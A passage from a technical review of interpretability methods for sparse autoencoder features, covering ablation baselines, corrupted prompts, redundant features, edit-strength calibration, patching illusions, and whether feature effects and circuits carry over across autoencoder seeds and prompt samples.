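| Replacement value | New coefficient | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −1.80 |
| Average over ordinary text | 0.2 | −1.68 |
| Value on the counterfactual prompt | 1 | −1.20 |
| Average over the task's own prompts | 2 | −0.60 |

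All four numbers are correct, but the largest is three times the smallest. A feature could therefore pass a fixed threshold in one study and fall below it in another without any disagreement about the model.

An SAE feature is usually zero, so replacing its value with an average can be less natural than replacing it with zero. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, repeats an example from Nanda in which the values of two neurons always lie on a circle. Their average is the centre of the circle, which the neurons never reach. Mean ablation of many SAE features can cause a similar problem, because it switches on, at a low level, every feature that is ever active in the dataset, but a real token activates only a small share of them.

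Patching in counterfactual values can't detect anything the two prompts share. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" misses any part of the model that makes it answer with a country. Zero ablation could find such a part, but wouldn't separate it from the parts that tell the two politicians apart.

### Corrupted prompts and output scores

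The usual set-up today, a matched second prompt and a logit difference, owes much to work from 2023 and 2024 on attention heads and MLP blocks. Many researchers then corrupted a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key words. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compared this with swapping in similar words, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, the noise method showed a clear peak in the measured effect of the MLP layers around layer 16. This peak was two to five times as high as the one from swapped words, which was barely visible.

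Noise also damaged the mechanism under study. In indirect object identification, certain heads in GPT-2 Small copy the right name to the end of the sentence, and on normal prompts they give that name 58% of their attention. After a swap they attended just as strongly to the other name, but after noise they gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the earlier heads that determine where the copying heads attend brought back the whole logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. Heimersheim and Nanda add that with slightly less noise the model may still give the right answer, so there is nothing to restore.

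The choice of words to swap also affected which heads were detected. Changing only the second mention of the subject missed most of the three copying heads, while changing the two names in the first clause revealed all three under almost every method.

Using probability as the score can hide components that work against the right answer. After the swap, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. For this reason, probability patching missed one of the two heads known to work against the right answer. With a stronger corruption, which replaced all the names, the probability was 0.0005 and both heads were missed, although both were still detectable using the logit difference. SAE features that oppose the correct answer would be just as easy to miss.

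The score can be an internal activation instead of the model's final output. Marks and colleagues found a circuit for continuing numbered lists in which one layer-3 feature promotes the next item, but the circuit didn't include anything that fed into that feature. Mueller reran the method with that feature's activation as the score and found earlier features for particular numbers, then for lists of numbers, then for increasing sequences.

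An output score can miss such steps because effects don't always carry through a chain. In Mueller's example from philosophy, a falling boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have lived if the boulder had never fallen. Similarly, feature A can strongly affect feature B, and B the output, while removing A leaves the output unchanged. A score measured inside the network recovers more of the mechanism but also includes features irrelevant to the behaviour. Mueller's circuit for the layer-3 feature, for example, included some that respond to numbered citations.

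### Patching features one at a time or together

Single patches can miss features that duplicate each other's work, like the two plural features A and B described earlier. This can happen if a later layer adds up their coefficients but doesn't respond to any total above 2, so that the score is $1.5 \times \min(A + B,\ 2)$. With both coefficients at 2, removing either feature alone leaves the score at 3.0, and removing both lowers it to 0. The interaction between them is the joint effect minus the two single effects:

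$$IE(A, B) - IE(A) - IE(B) = -3.0 - 0 - 0 = -3.0$$

If the interaction were zero, the two single effects would add up to the joint effect. Both features are easy to find by inserting them instead of removing them. On a singular prompt, where both coefficients are zero, inserting either one raises the score from 0 to 3.0. Mueller therefore recommends activating features where they are absent as well as removing them where they are present. More varied prompts also help to distinguish features. A feature for geographical terms and one for political terms may look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions about countries but be clearly distinguishable on a wider set.

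In a related case, the second part becomes active only after the first is gone. GPT-2 Small has backup heads that take over when a researcher ablates the heads that normally copy the name, so the researcher has to search again after the ablation to find the backups. Ablating the main heads still has a measurable effect, because the compensation is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate of about 70% compensation, which leaves about 30% of the original effect.

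It isn't clear how often full redundancy occurs. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown it in a large language model for parts that are active at the same time, and that when a behaviour has several causes, each usually contributes something. If so, patching one feature at a time more often underestimates a feature's effect than misses it entirely. Nobody can test every combination, since 100 features have 4,950 pairs and more than $10^{30}$ subsets. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds up a set one part at a time.

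Patching several components together can also have a larger effect than the sum of their individual effects. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* patched 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring MLP layers of GPT-2 XL at once. The highest effects were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sums of the single-layer effects, respectively. It would be a mistake to attribute these effects to the middle layer rather than to the whole group.

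Hoang and colleagues tested small groups of SAE features in Gemma-2-2B. In one task, the prompt assigns labels to certain trigger words, and the model has to give the right label for a new list of words. Nine features of a TopK SAE were active on nearly all prompts for this task. When the researchers set these nine to zero at the last token, accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%. When they instead zeroed random groups of nine features, matched for how often and how strongly they were active, accuracy averaged 93.6% across twenty groups.

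Across four tasks and three types of SAE, removing the selected group of features lowered accuracy by 4 to 82 percentage points, always more than removing random groups did on average. This is good evidence that the selected groups matter, but it doesn't show that each feature in them does, and Hoang and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

### Equalising the strength of two edits

An SAE's encoder computes coefficients in one quick step. For the same dictionary and the same active features $S$, a researcher can instead solve directly for the nonnegative coefficients that reconstruct the activation best:

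$$\min_{\mathbf{c} \ge 0} \Big\| \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b} - \sum_{i \in S} c_i \mathbf{v}_i \Big\|^2$$

Patching the same features with these refitted coefficients changes the edit's length, direction or both. A larger effect may be due only to the edit being longer. A fair comparison has to hold the edit's strength equal, and there are several ways to define strength.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, tested how much the definition matters. They used published dictionaries for two Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B, and patched fixed groups of 6 or 12 features. Most tests compared the model's logits for "is" and "are" after a subject and a prepositional phrase. The researchers patched in feature values from a sentence whose subject had the other grammatical number, added only the decoded change, and measured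 how far the logit difference moved towards that sentence's verb. They counted a transfer when that verb's logit exceeded the original verb's. For each input, the gap is the absolute difference between the effects of the refitted patch and the encoder's patch.

They scaled the refitted patch to match the encoder's patch in four ways:

- Total length: multiply the whole patch by one number, so that its length over all token positions is the same.
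- Length at each position: use a separate multiplier for each token.
- Output divergence: choose one multiplier, so that the patch moves the model's next-token probabilities equally far from those of the unpatched run, measured by KL divergence.
- Output divergence without the answers: do the same after removing the two answer tokens from the probabilities.

The first two rules can give quite different patches. Suppose the encoder's patch has length 3 at one token and 4 at the next, and the refitted patch has lengths 4 and 3. Both have a total length of 5, so the first rule changes nothing. The second rule shrinks the refitted patch by a quarter at the first token and stretches it by a third at the next.

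The table compares total length with output divergence. Gaps are in logits, and the last two columns show how many transfers were lost and gained relative to the encoder's patch.

| Model and answers | Inputs | Gap, length | Gap, divergence | Lost/gained, length | Lost/gained, divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, is/are | 165 | 0.056 | 0.015 | 1/2 | 1/0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, is/are | 62 | 0.033 | 0.008 | 0/0 | 0/0 |
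| Llama, 131,072 features, is/are | 188 | 0.160 | 0.017 | 10/1 | 0/1 |
| Llama, 32,768 features, is/are | 112 | 0.127 | 0.012 | 3/1 | 0/1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, himself/herself | 42 | 0.075 | 0.041 | 0/0 | 0/0 |
| Llama, 131,072 features, new sentences | 304 | 0.181 | 0.021 | 11/1 | 0/0 |

The last row is the most reliable, because Zhang and colleagues fixed the sentences and the analysis before they measured anything. The encoder's patch produced 175 transfers on the 304 inputs. When the refitted patch was matched to it on total length, 11 of those transfers were lost and 1 was gained on another input. When the two were matched on output divergence, every decision was the same as with the encoder's patch. The choice of matching rule therefore changed the outcome on about 4% of inputs, mostly because of small differences near the point where the two verbs tie.

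Matching divergence wasn't always best. On 24 of the "himself" and "herself" inputs, matching the patches' length at each position left a gap of 0.012, compared with 0.047 for matching divergence and 0.085 for matching total length. On these inputs, the refitted patches pointed in almost the same direction as the encoder's but spread their length differently over the tokens, a difference that a single multiplier can't correct.

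In a harder test, Zhang and colleagues built coefficients that made the patch point as far as possible from the encoder's, while keeping the reconstruction as good as the encoder's and the patch the same length at every position. In Gemma-2-9B, the average gap was 0.752, and 77 of 478 transfer decisions differed from those made with the encoder's patch. Two sets of coefficients can therefore be equally good by the usual measures and give edits of equal length, yet have clearly different effects. Matching output divergence cut the gap to 0.028 and the number of differing decisions to 8, although another 26 inputs couldn't be matched.

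Matching divergence does not establish a feature's true effect. The method uses the model's output on the same input being tested, and tunes the patch until the two outputs have changed by the same amount. Much of that change may be in the probabilities of "is" and "are", and the tuning then nearly fixes the quantity that the researcher measures.

Leaving out the two answers is a partial check, because other words can still carry information about the answer. On the new Llama sentences, it raised the gap only to 0.029 and lost two transfers. For "himself" and "herself", it made the gap larger than it was without scaling.

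The encoder's patch can't be treated as ground truth either, because the refitted coefficients reconstruct the activation at least as well. Agreement between the two doesn't show which is closer to what the model uses. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the calibration as a diagnostic that measures how much disagreement remains once the overall effect on the output is equal.

It also can't set the strength of an intervention in advance. A single multiplier, chosen on some Gemma-2-9B sentences and applied to others, reduced the average gap for the constructed patches only from 0.876 to 0.704, and the gap grew on 216 of 346 inputs.

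### When a patch activates an unused pathway

A patch can change the output in just the expected way without touching the pathway the model normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens when a researcher patches along a single direction $\mathbf{v}$ of length 1:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}_{source} - \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}$$

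Their construction adds two directions together. Activations along the first, called disconnected, differ between the prompts but have no effect on later parts of the model. Changing activations along the second, called dormant, would affect the output, but they have the same value on both prompts. Patching along either direction alone therefore does nothing. When the patch is along their sum, the difference in the disconnected part also changes the activation along the dormant direction, which changes the output.

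For example, suppose a network has three hidden units with values $(x, 0, x)$ for an input $x$, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals $x$. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the hidden units from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This matches the output for an input of 5, although the unit that normally carries the signal still holds 1.

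Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. They used DAS, which trains directions for their effect on the output, to find a direction for the order of the two names. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the patched model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Hidden units of the layer-8 MLP block | Residual stream after layer 8 |
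|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the MLP block seems important when patched alone, but not if we first remove the part that can't affect the output, or if we patch the whole vector. An MLP block can contain many such directions. GPT-2 Small's blocks map 3,072 hidden units to 768 outputs, so a subspace with at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions can't affect the output. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after they replaced the block's weights with random numbers, which makes it hard to argue that the block had learned to use the original direction.

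Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction can have a disconnected part. To show this, they apply the test to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Without its disconnected part, the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ becomes $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching along this new direction raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains.

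This proof depends on leaving the shortened direction at its new length of about 0.45. Wu and colleagues mention that the original code rescales it to length 1, which they say would make the problem worse. But the rescaled patch changes the hidden units by $(0, 1.6, 0.8)$ and the output by $2 \times 1.6 + 0.8 = 4$, which restores the full effect. The misleading direction would also pass the rescaled test, because this network's output depends on only one direction in its hidden layer, so the toy network can't show whether the test works.

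Wu and colleagues' other objections are stronger. The MLP direction flipped the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they take as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of a model often share such a signal, so one part that shifts the logit difference by half is notable. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, because it trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Such a direction may encode only the answer it was trained to produce.

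Part of the dispute is about what counts as the model's own mechanism. Makelov and colleagues accept that one could describe the MLP block as containing two signals that normally cancel, with the patch disturbing only one. They find this unlikely because it would have to be true of nearly every MLP block between two communicating parts. Both groups agree on the measurements, and the comparison with the whole vector is informative under either description.

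The problem is smaller for SAE features. A counterfactual patch changes each feature by that feature's own difference between the prompts. If one feature is disconnected and another dormant, the patch leaves the dormant one unchanged, so the two can't combine. SAE training also doesn't reward a direction for changing the output. Most SAEs in this literature work on the residual stream or on block outputs, not on the hidden units of an MLP block. In GPT-2 Small, Makelov and colleagues found no direction in the residual stream after layer 8 that is disconnected from all later components, and they recommend patching there.

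*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that a single feature's direction can contain a part that other features normally cancel, so the risk remains. Steering has a similar weakness because it activates a feature that was inactive. Successful steering shows that the model can respond to the feature's direction, but not that the model normally uses it.

### One feature, several output directions

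A single output score also hides how a feature's effect varies from prompt to prompt. Removing a feature always moves the activation along the same line, by $-f_i\mathbf{v}_i$, but later layers can turn this movement into different changes in the output. Hoang and colleagues, in work from July 2026, recorded the change in the logits of the whole vocabulary each time they removed a feature at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They used up to 64 contexts per feature and measured how well the changes agreed in direction:

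$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a \neq b}\cos(\Delta_a, \Delta_b)$$

$\Delta_a$ is the list of logit changes in context $a$, and $n$ is the number of contexts. If the feature always pushes the output in the same direction, $C$ is close to 1. For features with a low $C$, they checked for other patterns, such as effects that lie along one line but have opposite signs, or effects confined to a few dimensions.

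The first of two groups of features contained 239 that were active on nearly all prompts for tasks where the answer depends on the prompt, such as copying a word, applying an invented rule or translating. Three had a consistent direction, three had effects within a few dimensions, 74 had diffuse effects and 159 fitted none of these categories. The lack of a consistent direction makes sense for a feature that helps with copying, because it has to promote "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another.

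The second group came from a mask trained to change which country the model assigns to a city. Even here, only 25 of the 10,632 features with enough data had one consistent direction. Effects with some low-dimensional structure were more common, at 14% for the ReLU SAE, 36% for TopK and 30% for Matryoshka. The shares depend on thresholds Hoang and colleagues chose, and all the results come from one layer of one model. But consistent directions are so rare that modest changes to the thresholds would probably not make them common.

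These results don't contradict studies that report a stable effect on one logit difference. Suppose removing a feature lowers the logit of "are" by 1 in each of two contexts. It also lowers the logit of one unrelated word by 5, but that word is different in each context. The two lists of changes then have a cosine similarity of 1/26, or about 0.04. A researcher who scored only "are" against "is" would call the feature consistent and miss the larger changes.

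## Whether a feature's effect carries over to another autoencoder

Researchers usually say that a feature recurs if two SAEs trained from different seeds both contain a feature with nearly the same direction. Ablating the two features may still affect the model differently, because an ablation also depends on the feature's coefficients, which can differ between the SAEs even where the directions agree.

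Suppose features A and B come from different SAEs and point in the same direction. On three tokens, A has coefficients of 2, 1 and 0, while B has 2, 0 and 1. If the output depends only on the second token, ablating A changes the output but ablating B does not.

Bal describes an extreme case in a toy model, where a feature's direction can be correct even though the encoder never activates the feature when it should. Matching methods that ignore the sign of the cosine can also select a feature that points the opposite way from the true feature. This happened in one of Bal's checks, and steering in the assumed direction had a measured effect of exactly zero.

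Two autoencoders can also produce similar effects without sharing the same feature directions. Ghosh and colleagues ablated the features associated with one class of text and checked whether this mainly disrupted the classifier for that class. On Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million tokens scored about as well as the 500-million-token reference, although they share very few features with it. However, the test selects the best features separately for each SAE, so similar scores don't mean that any particular feature has a counterpart in the other SAE.

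### Ablating matched features in vision encoders

A more direct test is to ablate a feature, ablate its match in another SAE, and compare the two changes in the model's output. Li did this in November 2026 in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, using the vision encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP. A vision encoder splits an image into patches and computes an activation vector for each patch, so patches take the place of words.

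In each of three settings, Li trained five ReLU SAEs from different seeds and drew 128 random features from each. One-to-one matching then gave every feature a partner in each of the other four SAEs, which makes 5 × 128 × 4 = 2,560 matched pairs per setting. With $\delta$ for the change in the encoder's output after ablating a feature, and $\delta'$ for the change after ablating its match, the output error is

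$$\frac{\sum\|\delta'-\delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2}$$

The sums cover 500 images that Li hadn't used to train the SAEs. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. If the match's effect points the same way but is half as large, the error is 0.25, so the pair just passes. If ablating the match does nothing, the error is 1. A pair can't pass if the directions of its two effects differ by more than 30 degrees, whatever their sizes.

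In the table, a close match is a pair with a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both the directions and the encoder weights.

| Setting | Features per SAE | Active per token | Pairs that passed | Close matches | Close matches that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 304 (12%) | 512 | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 89% |

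Only close matches passed, so the number of passes in each setting depends largely on how many close matches it has. But 41% of the close matches at layer 6 failed. The results were almost the same on 500 new images, with 316, 1,045 and 1,783 passes.

Li developed the test on layer 11 of DINOv2 with 6,144 features, where 41% of pairs passed. Each setting in the table changes one thing from that setup. Switching to SigLIP made almost no difference. Halving the dictionary raised the pass rate to 70%, and moving to layer 6 lowered it to 12%. The SAEs at layer 6 are much less sparse than the others in the table, which may explain part of the drop.

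Almost no pairs passed in the control experiments. When the second SAE had random, untrained directions, none of the 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. SAEs trained on random data with the same covariance as the real activations produced one pass in 2,560 pairs at DINOv2 layer 11 and none for SigLIP. Li didn't run this control at layer 6. Li also kept the trained SAEs but gave each feature another feature's match, and none of those 4,608 pairs passed. These controls rule out chance as an explanation for the passes, but they are easy to beat, because an unrelated feature will almost never reproduce a specific effect.

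Another check used a copy of each SAE with the same directions but with the encoder weights shuffled among the features. Every feature then had a match with a direction cosine of 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed.

The pass rates are for single pairs of SAEs. If a feature's effect must carry over to all four other SAEs, only 8% of the sampled features pass at DINOv2 layer 6, 33% for SigLIP and 58% at DINOv2 layer 11.

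A match could also fail because the other SAE has split the feature into several. Li therefore tried to reproduce each feature's contribution with a weighted sum of all the other SAE's features. This raised the number of passes only slightly, to 345, 1,104 and 1,852. Among the pairs that weren't close matches, at most 11 passed in any setting.

This doesn't contradict Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable features share a reproducible space. A fixed weighted sum of one SAE's features may not reproduce a single feature of the other, even if removing the whole group has the same effect in both. Li didn't compare the effects of removing whole groups.

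The pass rates may also be low because the SAEs had little training data. Li used 4,000 images, which give about a million activation vectors for DINOv2, and each vector was used about 80 times in training. Since more data makes features more reproducible, SAEs trained on more images might pass more often.

### Predicting a failure from the edited layer

Running the rest of the encoder for every ablation takes time, so Li also compared what the two features add at the layer where the edit happens. Let $f_t$ and $f'_t$ be their coefficients on token $t$, and $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{v}'$ their directions, each of length 1. The layer error uses the same formula as the output error, with the features' contributions in place of their effects:

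$$\frac{\sum_t\|f'_t\mathbf{v}'-f_t\mathbf{v}\|^2}{\sum_t f_t^2}
=\frac{\sum_t f_t^2+\sum_t f_t'^2-2(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{v}')\sum_t f_tf'_t}{\sum_t f_t^2}
=1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the two directions. The coefficient cosine $\rho$ is the cosine between the two features' lists of coefficients on all tokens. The ratio $r$ is the norm of the match's list divided by the norm of the first feature's list.

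Features A and B from the earlier example have $c = 1$, $r = 1$ and $\rho = 4/5$, so their layer error is 2 − 1.6 = 0.4. For a more typical pair, suppose the direction cosine is 0.95, the coefficient cosine is 0.9 and the norms are equal:

$$1+1-2\times0.95\times0.9=0.29$$

This is above 0.25, so the pair is predicted to fail even though the directions are closely aligned. Rescaling the match wouldn't help, because even the best ratio, $r = c\rho$, gives an error of $1-(c\rho)^2$, which is 0.27 here.

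The usual cutoff for matching directions, a cosine of 0.7, is also loose by this formula. A layer error of at most 0.25 requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87. At a cosine of 0.7, the error is at least 0.51, even if the two features are active on exactly the same tokens. Many features that count as recurring in studies that compare directions would therefore fail this test.

Li compared two rules for predicting which pairs pass the output test. The layer rule predicts a pass if the layer error is at most 0.25. The cosine rule requires a direction cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71.

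| Wrong predictions out of 2,560 | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine rule | 57 | 66 | 86 |
| Layer rule | 34 | 23 | 34 |

Both rules predict the output test's result well, and most of the cosine rule's mistakes are pairs that pass when it predicts they will fail. Li had planned to check whether repeating the output test on other images would predict its result clearly better than the cosine rule does. Repeating the test did so in only one setting, by a margin of one pair, and in no setting on the new images. Researchers can therefore get most of the output test's information from directions and encoder weights, if they use a much stricter cutoff than 0.7 for the directions.

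Li chose the 0.25 bound, the cosine rule and the first two controls before measuring the three settings. Li added the layer error and the control with reassigned matches after the main results, so they are weaker evidence. The layer rule still kept its advantage on the new images and on a second sample of features.

Two matched features can have similar effects at the edited layer but different effects at the output. One pair had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451, and the disagreement persisted on a third set of images. Such cases are rare, and the layer rule is about 100 times faster per pair than the full test at DINOv2 layer 6, so it makes sense to screen matches with the layer rule and run the full test on the features that a claim depends on.

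Li couldn't establish whether matched features also have the same meaning, because the image labels available for the test provided names for fewer than one in ten of the sampled features.

### Similar tests on language models

These pass rates come from vision encoders and may be quite different for language models. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a paper under review, *Benchmarking cross-seed feature correspondence in sparse autoencoders*, that compares the ablation effects of matched features and tests whether one can replace the other.

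In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) trained six TopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and six on Gemma-3-1B. Within each group, the SAEs started from the same random weights but differed in one training choice, such as the learning rate or the order of the data. Noël could therefore treat features with the same index as the same feature. Noël measured how much ablating a feature at one token changed the next-token predictions.

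Researchers often measure an effect at the token where the feature's coefficient is largest. In Gemma-2-2B, the coefficient peaked at the same token in two SAEs for only 13.9% of features, compared with 3.5% by chance. Differences between the SAEs in a feature's effect accounted for 7.6% of the variance in the measurements. When Noël measured all six SAEs at the same tokens, that share fell to about zero. In Gemma-3-1B, it fell from 11.9% to 2.4%, or to 6.3% with another way of choosing the shared tokens.

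Much of the apparent disagreement therefore came from measuring at different tokens. But the shared tokens were only those where all six SAEs activated the feature, and just 55% of the features in Gemma-2-2B and 35% in Gemma-3-1B had enough of them. Li's test covers every token, so it also counts differences in where a feature is active. The two results are compatible if matched features have similar effects on tokens where both are active, but are not always active on the same tokens.

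The shared starting values also make Noël's SAEs more alike than SAEs from different seeds would be. Noël also matched features between published Gemma Scope SAEs of different widths and sparsity levels, and only 30 to 48% of the matched features had the same strongest token in both SAEs.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) changes the seed of both the language model and the SAE. In small transformers trained separately, at least 98% of SAE features had a match with a cosine above 0.5, and the average cosine was 0.89. But predictions about the causal effects of the model's parts transferred poorly, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.7. Two models can compute things differently, so this doesn't show how well effects carry over between SAEs trained on the same model.

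### Single-token features in three SAE families

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares single-token features, which are easy to identify in any SAE. Each responds to one word or piece of a word, including variants such as a capitalised form. If two SAEs each have a feature for the same word, researchers can compare the two features' effects without matching their directions.

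The study draws on 3.9 million published features from six language models and three SAE families: Gemma Scope (grouped with an older set for GPT-2), Llama Scope, and BatchTopK SAEs from the research community. Cho and colleagues ablated only a small part of these features, choosing those whose direction was much closer to one token's embedding than to any other token's. They subtracted each feature's contribution wherever it was active and measured the change in that token's logit.

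The test covered 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE family. In 178 of them, ablating single-token features lowered the token's logit significantly more than ablating random features of similar strength. Choosing features by their closeness to a token's embedding makes this result more likely, but the effect was still significant in eight of nine cases when the control features were equally close to an embedding.

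Cho and colleagues also checked how far the token fell in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer. They counted a token as recovered if the ablation no more than about doubled its rank number.

| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant drop | Tokens that recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 71% |
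| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | 96% |

"Recovered" is a slightly misleading term, because the token's rank is measured at the edited layer, before later layers can compensate. A rate of 98% means the ablation hardly changed that rank. Cho and colleagues take this to mean that other features in Llama Scope carry the same information. Ablations under Llama Scope also had less effect on later layers. Ablations at only 31 to 34% of starting layers significantly changed the reading at any later layer, compared with 92 to 100% under the other two families.

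The token's logit also falls in nearly all layers under Llama Scope, so the qualitative result carries over between families. The size and reach of the effect are less consistent, but Llama Scope appears only on Llama-3.1-8B and on DeepSeek-R1-8B, which is based on Llama, so the gap might come from the models rather than the SAEs. Gemma-3-1B provides better evidence that the SAE matters, because the recovery rate on that same model is 91% with one family and 68% with the other. On Gemma-2-2B, the two families hardly differ.

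Cho and colleagues compared 627 pairs of features for the same token on the two smaller Gemma models and found larger effects with BatchTopK than with Gemma Scope's JumpReLU. These activation functions decide which coefficients to keep, and features in a BatchTopK SAE compete for a limited number of places. This competition does not seem to explain the larger effects. TopK features also compete, but JumpReLU had larger effects than TopK in a controlled comparison of 142 features on layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B.

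The activation function therefore can't explain the difference by itself. The remaining candidates are the training data, the dictionary size and other details of training. However, the controlled result is fairly weak (p = 0.036) and comes from a single layer. Neither comparison includes Llama Scope, whose SAEs were trained with TopK and later converted to JumpReLU, so the cause of its high recovery rates is still unknown.

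Noël also had trouble reproducing the number of single-token features that Cho and colleagues reported, finding only 41 to 44% as many with the published procedure on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. This discrepancy concerns how common such features are, not what ablating them does.

### Transferring an attribution graph between seeds

Researchers may also want to know whether the connections between features carry over. In the same study that introduced the margin graph, Li tested this on Pythia-70M, using pairs of TopK SAEs at layers 3 and 4 trained from six seeds. For seed A, the attribution graph is the matrix

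$$W_A=E_A\,J\,D_A$$

The columns of $D_A$ are the feature directions at layer 3, the rows of $E_A$ are the encoder weights at layer 4, and $J$ describes how a small change at layer 3 affects layer 4. Because $J$ belongs to the language model, it is the same for every seed. If seed A's directions are combinations of seed B's, so that $D_A=D_BM$, and the same holds for the encoder weights, $E_A=NE_B$, then

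$$W_A=N\,W_B\,M$$

One seed's graph can then be calculated exactly from the other's without matching features one-to-one. In practice the combinations are only approximate, so Li scored each transfer by how much of the original graph it reproduced. A score of 1 means the transfer reproduced the graph exactly, and 0 means it did no better than predicting no connections.

For the whole graph, combining a few features at a time scored 0.57, while one-to-one matching scored 0.22. Only 20% of the directions could be written using a single direction from the other seed. Researchers who match features individually before comparing graphs will therefore miss much of what the graphs share.

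An attribution graph normally includes only the features active on a given token, which makes one seed's connections even harder to reproduce with another seed's features. When Li tried to reproduce the connections between seed A's active features, the score was 0.85 using all of seed B's features but 0.47 using only its active ones.

Most of the loss comes from features that just miss the TopK cutoff. These SAEs keep 32 features per token, so a feature can rank 32nd in one seed while its counterpart ranks 33rd in the other and disappears from the graph. Adding back the 10% of seed B's inactive features that were closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss. After the main analysis, Li ran a control that added back a random 10% instead, which recovered 11%.

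The score dropped by 0.34 between two SAEs with the same starting values but a different order of training data, almost as much as the 0.38 drop between seeds. The scores compare estimated connections, not the results of ablations, so a good transfer score doesn't guarantee that ablating the corresponding features would have the same effect. Keeping the features just below the cutoff is still a simple way to avoid much of the apparent disagreement when comparing graphs between SAEs.

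## Whether results hold across prompts, settings and evaluations

A result can also change when the experimenter keeps the same model and dictionary but draws new prompts, words them differently, changes a setting of the selection method or uses another evaluation. Most measurements of these changes come from circuits made of edges (connections between attention heads and MLP blocks), not SAE features. They are still relevant because researchers build feature circuits the same way, by estimating an effect on each prompt, averaging the estimates and keeping whatever passes a threshold. The changes may differ in size for feature circuits, since any one feature is inactive on most prompts.

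There is less direct evidence for SAE features. It comes mainly from Li and Subramani's ablations on indirect object identification and from an audit of SAE benchmarks.

### New samples of the same kind of prompt

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) studied edges on indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement and greater-than, a task in which the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1345 to the year 13" with a later year. When they patched the edges of GPT-2 Small exactly, one prompt at a time, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. With attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the estimates vary more between prompts than the effects do.

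This variation matters most for edges near the threshold. Suppose an edge's average effect is 0.11, the threshold is 0.10 and the search uses 100 prompts. The edge falls below the threshold in about 3% of samples if the standard deviation across prompts is half the mean, and in about 18% if the standard deviation equals the mean. A circuit with many such edges will differ from sample to sample even though the model works the same way.

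Méloux and colleagues compare two circuits by their Jaccard overlap, the number of edges in both divided by the number in either:

$$J(E_1,E_2)=\frac{|E_1\cap E_2|}{|E_1\cup E_2|}$$

The table gives averages over GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Overlap is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined, so two circuits of 100 edges that share 80 have an overlap of 80/120, or 0.67. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. For the first row, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples from the original dataset, sampling with replacement, and reran the search on each.

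| What changed | Average overlap | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample of the same data | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New dataset of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
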